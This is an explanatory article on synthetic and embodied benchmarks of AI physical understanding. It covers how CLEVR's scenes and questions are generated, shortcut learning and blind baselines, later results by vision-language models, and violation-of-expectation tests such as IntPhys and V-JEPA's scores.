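# Synthetic and embodied tests of physical understanding in AI: CLEVR, PHYRE and embodied question answering

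## What these tests are and what they are meant to show

Synthetic and embodied tests of physical understanding evaluate AI systems in simulated scenes. A graphics or physics program produces the scene, and the system has to describe it, predict what will happen in it, change it, or move around inside it. Three well-known tests appeared between 2016 and 2019, and researchers have built many more since. CLEVR is a set of questions about pictures of simple solid shapes. In embodied question answering (EQA), a simulated agent searches a house for the answer to a question. PHYRE is a set of puzzles about falling and colliding objects.

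In this field, physical understanding is the ability to predict, explain and bring about what objects do in situations the system has not met before. The requirement that the situations be new matters most. *PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which four species of non-human primates learned to solve physics puzzles and then struggled with related ones. An animal can learn a solution without understanding why it works, so testing its understanding requires a new puzzle.

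People have a fast, untaught sense of how objects fall, collide, support and hide one another, which psychologists call intuitive physics. Mitko and Fischer (2020), in *When it all falls down*, note that people use it to fill a coffee cup, stack things in a refrigerator or step around a patch of ice. This sense is good but fails in some cases. Vicovaro (2023), in *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, reviews an experiment in which volunteers tried to drop a ball on a target while walking. About half let go directly above the target and missed, because a ball released by a moving hand keeps moving forward as it falls. Croom and Firestone (2024), in *Tangled Physics*, note that people judge well whether a tower of blocks will topple or how a poured liquid will divide, but found that volunteers could not tell strong knots from very weak ones in photographs or videos, even with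 diagrams.

Psychologists still disagree about why people misjudge physical events. Some think the mind runs something like a video game's physics engine and goes wrong mainly on artificial problems, while others think it relies on rules of thumb. A test's correct answers therefore have to come from physics rather than from human judgments. Human scores are a useful separate comparison, but matching them is not always an achievement. People judge knots poorly, for example, so a model could match them on a test about knots and still do badly.

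### Why researchers simulate

A synthetic benchmark is a fixed set of test items built from scenes that a program draws. The program also records each object's position, shape and speed, so the tester knows the right answer exactly.

Simulation also lets the tester change one thing while keeping everything else the same. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs of clips that are identical except for one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both clips, but in one it never comes out. Any difference in a system's response to the two clips must then be due to the missing ball. *WorldBench* (2026) applies the same principle to whole topics, with separate measurements for physical concepts, constants and material properties.

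Synthetic tests are also cheaper to make. For the original *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016), a program wrote about a million questions on 100,000 images. In simulation, an agent learning by trial and error can also hit walls many times without breaking anything. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) uses simulated houses partly to avoid the safety, privacy and expense problems of real robots. The usual complaint, repeated in *PhysVista* (2026), is that simulated scenes often lack the visual complexity and variety of real footage.

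### Four things a tester can ask for

A tester can ask a system to describe a scene as it stands, much as a friend on the phone might ask how many mugs are on the kitchen table and whether the blue one is left of the kettle. Answering questions in words about an image or video is called visual question answering (VQA), and CLEVR is a test of this kind. Nothing in a CLEVR picture moves, so CLEVR involves no physics in the strict sense, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out. It is included here because a system that cannot tell which object is where has no basis for predicting what the objects will do.

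The tester can also ask for a judgement or prediction about an event, as when you see a plate sticking too far over the edge of a worktop and know it will fall. Testers can extend this task by asking why something happened or what would have happened otherwise. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) sorts test questions into descriptive, predictive, explanatory and counterfactual ones.

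A harder task is to intervene, or make something happen, as you do when you steady a rocking table by pushing a folded napkin under its short leg. You have to find an action that works rather than choose from a list of answers. In PHYRE, the action is to place one or two balls in the scene so that, once the simulation runs, one object ends up touching another.

Finally, a tester can leave the evidence out of view, so the system has to move to find it. A system that sees from a position inside a space and chooses its own movements is called an embodied agent, whether it is a robot or exists only in a simulator. In embodied question answering (EQA), the agent starts at a random spot in an unfamiliar house, without a map, and has to answer a question such as "What colour is the car?"

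Most tests only have the system observe, including 11 of the 16 benchmarks that Melnik and colleagues survey. The other 5 let it act. The survey leaves out most robotics tests because they focus on skills such as control and navigation. One reason to keep a test simple is that its failures are easier to diagnose. Das and colleagues give the example of asking an agent how many rooms contain chairs. If it answers wrongly, it may have misread the question, failed to recognise a chair, taken a wrong turning or lost count, and the final answer doesn't show which.

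### The systems under test

Much of the early work trained neural networks on the benchmark itself. The network trains on many items, often with their answers, and is then tested on new items generated by the same program, so it can easily learn patterns specific to that program's output.

Video-prediction models learn from ordinary footage instead. Meta's V-JEPA learns by filling in blanked-out parts of videos. Without training it further, Garrido and colleagues gave it clips of possible and impossible events and measured how far its predictions were from what came next. They used that distance as a measure of surprise, much as psychologists use the time an infant spends staring.

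Vision-language models (VLMs), which include the familiar general-purpose assistants, take images and text as input and reply in text. Researchers usually test them without any special training. VLMs remain well behind people on everyday visual judgement. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 VLMs on 522 questions about images and video clips, including questions on what fits where and what happens next. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% right, while human volunteers got 93.1%.

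Even without the special training, the test may not be clean, because these models were trained on much of the internet, including benchmarks. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that just mentioning the dataset's name raised models' accuracy on it.

### Clever Hans, shortcuts and blind baselines

In 1904 a horse called Hans was famous in Germany for doing arithmetic. His owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager, looked for trickery and found none.

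In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports holding up number cards so that no person present could see the numbers. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. For addition, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the result. Pfungst then fitted large blinders. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never looked at the things he was supposed to count. His cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number.

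The jerk of the head was a shortcut, a regularity in the test that yields right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. Neural networks often learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Johnson and colleagues designed CLEVR, whose name alludes to the horse, with this danger in mind.

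The usual check is to run a blind baseline, a system that answers without seeing the scene. Its score shows how well a system can do without looking, and testers compare it with the chance level, the score that random guessing would get. On CLEVR's questions about an object's size, colour or shape, blind baselines scored close to 50%, 12.5% and 33.3%, the chance levels for two sizes, eight colours and three shapes.

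Suppose instead a test has 1,000 questions with two options each, "the tower falls" and "the tower stands". Chance level is 50%, and a blind system scores 60%. Luck is a poor explanation, because a coin-flipper's score on 1,000 questions typically differs from 50% by only about 1.6 points. On 20 questions, a coin-flipper would reach 60% about one time in four. Something in the 1,000 questions must hint at the answers. Perhaps "falls" is correct 600 times and the blind system always picks it.

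Now suppose a system that does see the towers scores 75%. That is 25 points above chance, but the blind rule alone would earn 10 of those points. If the system works out a share *k* of the answers and uses the blind rule for the rest, and the ones it works out are a fair sample, then 0.75 = *k* + 0.6(1 − *k*), so *k* is 0.375. Had the blind score been 50%, the same 75% would have meant that the system worked out half the answers.

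Real tests can be much worse than this. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models the questions from six widely used general and medical benchmarks with the images removed, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. Accuracy fell markedly when the prompt said that there was no image and told the model to guess, so a blind baseline run that way understates the problem. Asking for written answers instead of offering options helps. Without the images, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% on Guo and colleagues' written-answer questions, and most of its correct answers were to questions with two possible answers.

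A blind baseline also measures only what a system can already answer, and the system could learn to answer more. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only model on four fifths of a test's questions and answers, then scored it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had covered every question. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial questions about video, the score rose from 25.5 to 39.1. On MMStar, whose designers had already filtered out questions that language models could answer without the image, it rose from 24.2 to 29.5. An ordinary blind test would have rated the two benchmarks about equally sound. The patterns a model learns this way can be very simple. In another test's questions about which object is closer, books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, while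 a bookcase was the right answer in none of the 42 that mentioned one.

Blind tests, in which a system gets no images, cannot detect shortcuts that lie in the images themselves. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. A blind test would have missed this shortcut, since a system without the images would have scored at chance.

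### Two questions about any score

A high score leaves open whether the test requires the ability its designers meant to measure, and whether that ability carries over to new tasks, real images and real robots, which researchers call transfer. They call the loss of performance between a simulator and the physical world the sim-to-real gap.

Whether a high score requires an ability and whether that ability works outside the test are separate questions. In one possible test, a system sees rendered towers of wooden blocks and predicts whether each will fall. If the tall towers mostly fall and the short ones mostly stand, a system that only measures height can score 95%. If the designer gives both groups the same mix of heights and removes every other giveaway, a system can reach 95% only by working out whether the weight above each block rests over that block. That system might still score only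 55% on photographs of books piled on a desk, because it assumes that all objects are equally dense and so misjudges the weight of a dictionary relative to a paperback. A structural engineer could score 95% on the first version by using an understanding that applies anywhere, but her score would look the same as that of the system that measures height.

Johnson and colleagues warned when they introduced CLEVR that a program hand-built for its world of shapes might do well on the test but would not generalise to real settings. More recently, V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which tests whether a system can tell possible clips from impossible ones. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a successor with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA scored about 54% on it, where chance is 50% and people score 96%. The two scores are consistent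 with V-JEPA having passed the older test without understanding, but also with it having real understanding that failed in richer scenes.

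## Questions about rendered still scenes: CLEVR

Before CLEVR, researchers tested visual question answering mostly on photographs, and many of the answers were easy to guess. Johnson and colleagues give the example "What covers the ground?" People often ask this about snowy pictures, so a system can often answer "snow" correctly without using the image. Wrong answers were also hard to interpret, because a system might have failed to recognise an object, reasoned badly or lacked everyday knowledge. CLEVR, short for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning, uses pictures of plain solids, which are easy to recognise and which everyday knowledge doesn't help with. Its designers wanted the difficulty to come from chaining simple steps, such as finding an object, looking to its left and counting what is there.

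### Building the scenes and questions

A program first generates a random scene record, which lists three to ten objects and gives each one a position on the ground, a shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), a size (small or large), a material (shiny "metal" or matte "rubber") and one of eight colours. That allows 96 kinds of object. The graphics program Blender then renders the picture, with slightly different lighting and camera position each time. Every object has to be at least partly visible, and no two objects may line up too closely in the picture, so it is usually clear which one is further left.

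Words like "behind" depend on context in ordinary English, and Johnson and colleagues found it hard to generate questions that matched people's usage. They settled for a geometric rule, in which one object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's viewing direction, projected onto the ground. By this rule a cube at the back left of the scene is "behind" a sphere at the front right, though few people would describe it that way.

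Each question has an English wording and a functional program, a chain of simple operations that a computer can run on the scene record to get the answer. For "How many red things are there?" the program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. Other operations find everything to the left of an object, find everything that shares its colour, look up its size, compare two numbers or combine two sets. (Das and colleagues later borrowed this way of writing questions for EQA.)

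The questions come from 90 families. Each family has one program with blanks in it and, on average, four English wordings with the same blanks. In "How many ... things are there?", for instance, the blanks take a colour and a material. Some families have as many as 19 blanks, so 90 families are enough to produce 999,968 questions about 100,000 images, and 853,554 of the questions are unique. The training set has 70,000 of the images, and the validation and test sets have 15,000 each. About 17,000 of the 150,000 test questions also appear word for word in the training set.

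Most ways of filling the blanks give bad questions. Johnson and colleagues call "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" ill-posed if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, because it has no single answer. They call it degenerate if the scene has only one cube, because the mention of the sphere is unnecessary. Their program fills in the blanks one at a time and uses the scene record to rule out combinations early if they can't give a good question. For example, it doesn't try questions about a sphere in a scene that has none.

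This filtering matters because generated questions can be flawed. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) generated 600 new questions from CLEVR's scene records, 150 of each of four types, and checked them against the records. In 93 of them, the object asked about was not unique. Another 24 had more than one correct answer, and 21 had an answer that contradicted the scene. Only 56 of the 150 questions about spatial relations passed the check.

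Finally, the program discards questions whose answers are too common in their family until the answers are roughly even. This worked well for questions about an object's attributes, where baselines that never saw the image scored at chance, but less well elsewhere. A scene has at most ten objects and a question usually concerns only a few of them, so small counts are hard to avoid. Always giving the most common answer got 35% of counting questions right, and a network that read only the question got 42%. The same network got 60% on questions about whether something exists, where chance is 50%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that longer descriptions helped it guess, since a scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube".

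### A question worked through

To show how a right answer can skip the reasoning, Johnson and colleagues use the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The scene has a small brown cube at the front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The program has seven steps:

1. Take all the objects.
2. Keep the cylinders, which leaves the grey one.
3. Check that exactly one object is left.
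4. Find everything behind it, which is the large cube.
5. Keep the cubes. The large cube stays.
6. Check again that exactly one object is left.
7. Report its colour, brown.

The question is well-posed. It is also not degenerate, because the scene has two cubes and "the cube" alone would not identify one. But both cubes are brown, so a system that ignores "behind the cylinder" will still answer correctly.

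To detect this, Johnson and colleagues cut steps from the beginning of the program, run what remains on the whole scene, and see whether the answer changes. The steps that check for a single object have to accept several, because otherwise a shortened program would stop with an error.

| Pruned program | Objects left at the end | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cubes that are behind anything at all | large cube | brown |
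| Keep all cubes | both cubes | brown |
| Keep everything | both cubes and the cylinder | brown and grey |

The cuts stop just before one would change the answer. This leaves the "effective question", "What color is the cube?", which takes four steps instead of seven.

On questions about attributes, the accuracy of every 2016 system fell steadily as the number of steps in the effective question increased. Accuracy had no clear relation to the number of steps in the program, so that measure alone would suggest that long chains of reasoning gave the systems no trouble. Researchers needed the programs to tell the two measures apart.

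### The results in 2016

Johnson and colleagues trained six methods on CLEVR, two of which saw only the questions. The best method combined an image network and a text network with spatial attention, which lets a system give more weight to some parts of the picture than to others. The researchers also gave 5,500 test questions to crowdworkers and took the majority answer of three people for each. Later papers give the human score as 92.6%.

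No system could compare two objects. All of them scored about 50%, which is chance, on yes-or-no questions such as "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?" The best system could find an object and read its attributes, scoring 93% on attribute questions that involved one spatial relation, but it apparently had no way to store one object's size while looking up the other's. It also scored 92% on questions with two relations in a row, but only 74% on questions with two separate branches joined by "and".

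The systems also counted poorly. The best scored 52%, compared with 42% for the network that saw only the question. By the calculation used earlier for the falling towers, it worked out about one count in six and could have guessed the rest.

The systems also handled spatial words poorly. Someone can often find the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere by looking for a purple cube in the front half of the picture. Johnson and colleagues reran the programs with every spatial relation replaced by a position in the image, so that "in front of the sphere" became "in the front half", and set aside the questions whose answers stayed the same. The best system did much worse on the remaining attribute questions, and on the remaining existence questions no system beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the systems had learned positions in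 the image instead of what the spatial words mean.

In the most telling experiment, the cubes in the training pictures were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and the cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. In the test pictures, the two shapes swapped palettes, while spheres could be any colour in both sets. The best system's accuracy on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. Its accuracy on spheres hardly changed, so the new pictures were not harder in general. The system had seen both cubes and red objects in training, but it had also learned that cubes are not red, and it often answered accordingly even when shown a red cube.

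### Near-perfect scores within two years

Models soon answered CLEVR's questions more accurately than the crowdworkers had. In 2017 DeepMind's relation networks, which compare every pair of places in the picture, scored 95.5%. Later that year Perez and colleagues reached 97.7% with FiLM, which lets the question change how the system processes the picture. An image network computes many feature maps, each a grid of numbers that shows where some visual pattern occurs. For each map *F*, FiLM uses the question to choose two numbers, γ and β, and replaces *F* with γ*F* + β. A question about red things can therefore strengthen the maps that respond to red and weaken others.

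In 2018 Hudson and Manning's MAC reached 98.9% accuracy on CLEVR. It runs a series of identical units, each of which attends to part of the question, retrieves information from the image and updates a memory. Johnson and colleagues thought the 2016 systems lacked such a memory.

A neuro-symbolic system by Yi and colleagues reached 99.8% the same year. Neuro-symbolic systems use neural networks to perceive and ordinary programs to reason. In this one, networks turn the picture back into the kind of scene record CLEVR generated it from, and the question back into a functional program. A computer then runs the program on the record.

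That last result is impressive, but the system is close to the hand-built program that Johnson and colleagues had warned would not generalise. Yi and colleagues' networks learned to recognise objects and parse questions, while the designers supplied the attributes and the operations a question can call for. Johnson and colleagues advised using CLEVR alongside other VQA datasets and not treating accuracy on it as a goal.

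The colour swap also remained a problem for FiLM, which scored 98.3% on questions about pictures with the familiar palettes and 75.6% after the swap, even though many of those questions did not depend on the swapped colours. So a model could be nearly perfect on CLEVR without treating colour and shape as independent.

### New combinations and human wording

CLOSURE (Bahdanau and colleagues, 2019) tests new combinations in the questions rather than the pictures. It takes phrases from CLEVR's questions, such as "another cube that is the same size as the brown cube", and puts them in places where CLEVR never does. Every word and operation is still familiar, but systems that had scored around 97 to 99% on CLEVR often failed. A module network, which assembles itself from a separate small network for each operation, also failed often, even when given the correct program, because its modules had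 learned to work with the particular modules they were combined with in training.

In 2017, Johnson and several co-authors released CLEVR-Humans, which pairs CLEVR's images with questions written by people. In *NePTune*, Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025) report that two recent neuro-symbolic systems, LEFT and NeSyCoCo, score above 99% on CLEVR but about 56% on CLEVR-Humans.

Most of the loss seems to come from the language rather than from a failure to understand the scenes. A person might ask which object is nearest the red cube, but CLEVR has no operation for distance. When a language model translated people's questions into the two systems' formats, only 64% and 70% of the resulting programs ran without an error. Kamali and Kordjamshidi then changed one part at a time. Replacing the part that recognises objects and their attributes with a VLM raised the score from 56% to 68%. Allowing programs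 in ordinary Python, with loops and conditions, raised it to 88%. The near-perfect scores on CLEVR had depended on questions that always fitted a fixed list of operations.

### Moving to photographs: GQA and NLVR2

Two benchmarks from 2019 were designed to keep some of CLEVR's control while using real pictures. One of them, Hudson and Manning's GQA, keeps CLEVR's use of programs. According to *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (Zakari, Owusu and colleagues, 2022), it has 113,018 photographs and about 22.7 million questions, which a program generated from 524 patterns. The designers wrote 250 of these patterns and took the other 274 from an earlier set of human questions. Each photograph comes with a scene record, as in CLEVR, but people had to write the record from what they saw.

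GQA's realistic images make its answers less reliable than CLEVR's. Zakari and colleagues list annotation errors, odd phrasing and a fair number of ambiguous questions in GQA. CLEVR's scene records are complete because the images are rendered from them. Nobody lists every spoon in a photograph of a kitchen, so the answer key can be wrong about how many there are or which one is "the" spoon.

GQA is also easier to guess. Hudson and Manning reported 42.1% for a baseline that saw only the question, 54.1% for strong systems of the time and 89.3% for people, so seeing the photograph added only 12 points for those systems. In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025), eleven recent VLMs scored between 79% and 91% on a multiple-choice version of GQA. The answer options make that version easier, so those scores can't be compared directly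 with the human 89.3%.

NLVR2, by Suhr and colleagues, has no programs. A system sees two photographs and a sentence, and has to say whether the sentence is true of them. People wrote the sentences by looking at several pairs of photographs and finding something true of some pairs and false of others. The same sentence therefore appears with both answers, so reading the sentence alone gives a system almost no help. The 107,292 examples use 29,680 different sentences, with far more natural variety than CLEVR's templates allow. But when a system gets an example wrong, there is no program to show which step was hard.

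### Current models on CLEVR-style scenes

Vision-language models now answer most CLEVR questions without special training on the dataset. Kamali and Kordjamshidi tested InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which answered 90% correctly. It scored 98.6% on comparing attributes, where every system was at chance in 2016, and 74.6% on counting, its weakest question type. It also scored 86% on CLEVR-Humans, well above the two neuro-symbolic systems that had nearly perfect scores on CLEVR.

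These figures may overstate the model's ability, because CLEVR has been public for a decade and VLMs may have trained on it, a risk Kamali and Kordjamshidi raise about popular benchmarks in general. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) point out in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* that tests of CLEVR's generation guard against shortcuts in the questions and pictures, but not against prior exposure.

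Results in *Reason-RFT* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) suggest that some models may score well on CLEVR partly because they are familiar with its pictures. The paper used CLEVR-Math, which adds simple arithmetic to CLEVR scenes, and Super-CLEVR, which has vehicles in place of the blocks. On the blocks, the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B scored 98.6% and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 68.1%. On the vehicles they scored 42.1% and 34.3%. Vehicles are harder to tell apart, which could explain why both models scored lower on them. Familiarity with CLEVR's pictures would also explain why Qwen's lead shrank from about 30 points to about 8.

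Both models are now old, but counting accuracy still depends heavily on the kind of picture. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number of dots in synthetic images of up to 60 dots 96 to 100% of the time, depending on the set-up. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, it was exactly right about half the time and off by three or four on average. Claude Sonnet 5 was exactly right 58 to 80% of the time on the dots and less than 26% of the time on the photographs. Some photographs contain more objects than any of the dot images, so realism is not the only difference. Still, these models' scores on clean rendered images greatly overstate how well they count objects in photographs.

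*CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep track of a scene's spatial relations when the viewpoint changes. It uses 100 new scenes rendered with CLEVR's software and asks which objects are left, right, in front or behind, mostly from a viewpoint the model has not seen, such as a quarter of the way round the table. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both wrong and missing relations. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.2, GPT-5.2 scored 80.3, and three Chinese models scored between 71 and 73. Quarter turns were hardest, because left and right become front and behind. Wrong answers on these usually leaned towards the relations as seen from the original side or the opposite one.

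When Vellamcheti and colleagues put 20 scenes into one prompt, Gemini's score fell to 68.2. They also checked whether a model's answers about a scene could all be true of a single arrangement of objects. For Gemini this held in 97% of scenes shown alone and 1% of scenes shown together. Replacing the other 19 scenes with irrelevant text of the same length restored much of the accuracy, so the length of the prompt was not the main cause. A model that had formed a stable layout of each scene should not lose it when other scenes are in the prompt. Three people answered about 180 questions on three of the synthetic scenes and scored 84.9, but this sample is too small to support a strong comparison with humans.

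Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, found a close parallel to the 2016 finding about image position. Dan rendered scenes of CLEVR-like solids and wrote true-or-false statements about them. The flat picture suggests the right answer for half of the statements and the wrong answer for the other half. In one scene, a pink cube 1.12 units wide would fit in the 1.85-unit gap between a cylinder and a sphere. But the cube is closer to the camera, so in the image it is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit. When Dan gave them a map of the scene from above, all three answered that it would.

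Overall, the three models scored between 76% and 86%, but they did 18 to 37 points worse on statements where the picture misleads. Part of that gap arose because the misleading items for "touching" and "between" were also the ones with hidden contacts or borderline cases. Without those two relations, the gap is 7 to 29 points. On misleading statements about whether something fits, GPT-5.5 was right only 33% of the time on scenes of medium difficulty, which is worse than chance. Dan ran the models at low reasoning effort, and high effort raised that score to 57%.

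When Dan supplied the objects' coordinates and an exact definition of each relation, the same models answered 99 to 100% correctly. CLEVR's designers made the pictures simple so that the reasoning would be the hard part, but these models reason easily once they have the layout and have trouble getting it from the picture. Scores on CLEVR's own questions don't show this weakness, because an object's position in the picture rarely conflicts with its position on the ground. For example, the object lower in the picture is nearly always the one in front.

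CLEVR's still-image successors don't test physics either, and a model could answer every question correctly without knowing that a ball placed on a slope will roll. CLEVRER, a later benchmark, shows similar objects moving and colliding.

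## Judging whether a filmed event is physically possible

Several tests of AI systems copy violation of expectation, a method psychologists use to study babies. Babies can't say whether a ball should have come out from behind a screen, but they look at some events for longer than others. An experimenter therefore shows a baby two similar events, one possible and one impossible, and times how long the baby looks at each.

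In 1985 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung through a half circle, like a drawbridge. Once the babies had grown bored, the experimenters put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where the box would block it. In the impossible event, it swung all the way over, as if the box had gone. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, and the psychologists concluded that the babies knew the hidden box was still there.

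The researchers deliberately bored the babies with the full swing first, so a baby drawn only to new movements should have looked longer at the possible event. But looking time shows only that something held the baby's attention. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues argued that babies might prefer the impossible event because the screen moves further in it. Similar doubts have come up about machines.

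### Four clips made from the same frames

Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, turned the method into a benchmark. They drew on research finding that infants understand hidden objects and continuous paths at two to four months, support at about six months, and gravity and inertia at eight to ten. IntPhys tests three principles: objects don't pop in and out of existence (object permanence), rigid objects keep their shape (shape constancy), and objects don't jump from place to place (continuity).

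The clips come in sets of four. In a simple set on object permanence, each clip starts with one or two objects. A screen rises, hides everything, and drops again to show one or two objects. The event is possible if the number stays the same and impossible if it changes. The two impossible clips contain exactly the same frames as the two possible ones, joined differently, so a system can't judge a clip from any single frame and has to connect the end with the beginning.

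Some changes happen in plain view and others behind a screen. The hardest clips contain two violations that cancel out, such as an object that vanishes and later returns, so comparing the start of the clip with the end doesn't reveal them. Each principle has 3,600 test clips.

Riochet and colleagues trained networks on 21 hours of video showing only possible events. Their better network picked the wrong clips as impossible in 7% of sets when the violation of object permanence was visible, and in 52%, no better than guessing, when it was hidden. The crowdworkers also found hidden violations harder. Judging clips one at a time, they were wrong on 18% of visible violations of permanence and 30% of hidden ones, and on 28% and 47% for continuity.

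### Turning a prediction into a surprise score

For a video-prediction model, prediction error replaces looking time. The model takes a few frames of a clip and predicts what follows. The prediction is a representation, a list of numbers that the network uses to describe the frames. The researchers then compute the representation of the frames that actually follow and add up the differences:

*S* = |*p*₁ − *a*₁| + |*p*₂ − *a*₂| + …

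Here the *p*'s are the predicted numbers and the *a*'s the actual ones. They repeat this at points along the clip, and the average of *S* is the clip's surprise score. A pair counts as an error if the possible clip scores as high as the impossible one or higher:

pairwise error = (pairs where *S*(possible) ≥ *S*(impossible)) ÷ (all pairs)

Riochet and colleagues apply the same idea to sets of four clips, comparing the total score for the two possible clips with the total for the two impossible ones.

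Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and should come out on the other side. When the ball is due, the model predicts the representation (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), though real representations have many more than three numbers. In the possible clip, the ball appears, the actual representation is (0.7, 0.3, 0.5), and the surprise is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3. In the impossible clip, the ball does not appear, the actual representation is (0.2, 0.2, 0.3), and the surprise is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9.

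| Invented surprise scores | Ball rolls in | Ball goes behind screen | Ball is due out | Afterwards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible clip | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Impossible clip | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The impossible clip has the higher average, so the model gets this pair right. Suppose a second pair comes from a busier scene, where everything is harder to predict, and the averages are 0.6 for the possible clip and 0.7 for the impossible one. The model gets this pair right too, so its pairwise error is zero. But no single cut-off separates the possible clips from the impossible ones, because the busy possible clip (0.6) scores higher than the quiet impossible one (0.5). A robot, or a person watching one clip at a time, has the harder problem of judging each clip without a matching one to compare it with.

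Garrido and colleagues report that V-JEPA's average surprise on IntPhys clips about object permanence was roughly 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones, a gap smaller than the usual variation between clips. They found that the highest surprise in a clip works better for judging single clips, while the average works better for comparing pairs.

### What V-JEPA learned from ordinary video

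Garrido and colleagues trained their main V-JEPA model on three collections of video. By far the largest is HowTo100M, about 15 years of online tutorials on things like cooking. The others show everyday activities and short hand movements. In training, V-JEPA predicts a representation of large blocks missing from a clip about three seconds long. It can therefore leave out details, such as every leaf on a tree, that a network predicting pixels would have to get right.

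V-JEPA scored 98% on pairs from IntPhys, 66% on GRASP, a simulated test of ten principles, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. Untrained copies of the network, used as a baseline, were near chance on IntPhys but reached 58% on GRASP's questions about support, which suggests that some pairs can be told apart without any training.

VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, barely beat the untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer in text. Garrido and colleagues concluded that predicting in a learned representation space is enough to acquire an understanding of intuitive physics.

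The comparison with the text models was uneven, though. They had to watch two clips and say which was impossible, while the researchers inferred V-JEPA's answer from its prediction errors. The text models are also old, and more time to reason helps such models on related tasks. In *Beyond Static Vision*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether someone had inserted a wrong frame into a clip of a moving fluid. GLM-4.1V got 54% right when it answered directly and 79% when it reasoned first.

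V-JEPA did best on tests about a single object. On GRASP it scored 98% for support and 75% for gravity, but it showed no reliable gain over untrained networks for collisions or for solidity, the rule that objects can't pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects are too rare in the training videos, or that V-JEPA needs a higher frame rate to capture them.

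A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of different tutorials still got more than 70% of IntPhys pairs right for every principle, while one trained only on the hand-movement clips was close to chance. Garrido and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that a system needs built-in "core knowledge" of objects to understand intuitive physics. The result shows that a network can pass IntPhys without such knowledge, but it is weak evidence about whether babies have it.

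V-JEPA also outscored people on IntPhys's private test set. When the researchers compared clips in pairs, its error rate was under 0.3% for each principle, against 12.5% to 30% for crowdworkers. On single clips, its error rates were 19% to 30%, against 24% to 38% for people. The 98% score therefore overstates how accurately V-JEPA can classify a single clip.

The scores depend on settings too. For each principle, Garrido and colleagues used the number of context frames that gave the best result, and they describe the outcome as the best performance attainable. They found that using a single setting throughout lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly. The IntPhys result looks solid. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) lists 92% and 89% for two sizes of V-JEPA, and *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) reports 84% for its successor, V-JEPA 2, with a fixed amount of context. The GRASP result is less certain.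 With one fixed scoring set-up, *Time-JEPA* (2026) got 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, which is chance level.

### IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the V-JEPA study, built IntPhys 2 because IntPhys had become too easy. It has 1,416 clips, each about ten seconds long, made with a video-game engine that renders realistic light and moving shadows. In some clips, an object is hidden because the camera turns away and back. IntPhys 2 tests permanence, continuity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), as IntPhys did, and adds solidity.

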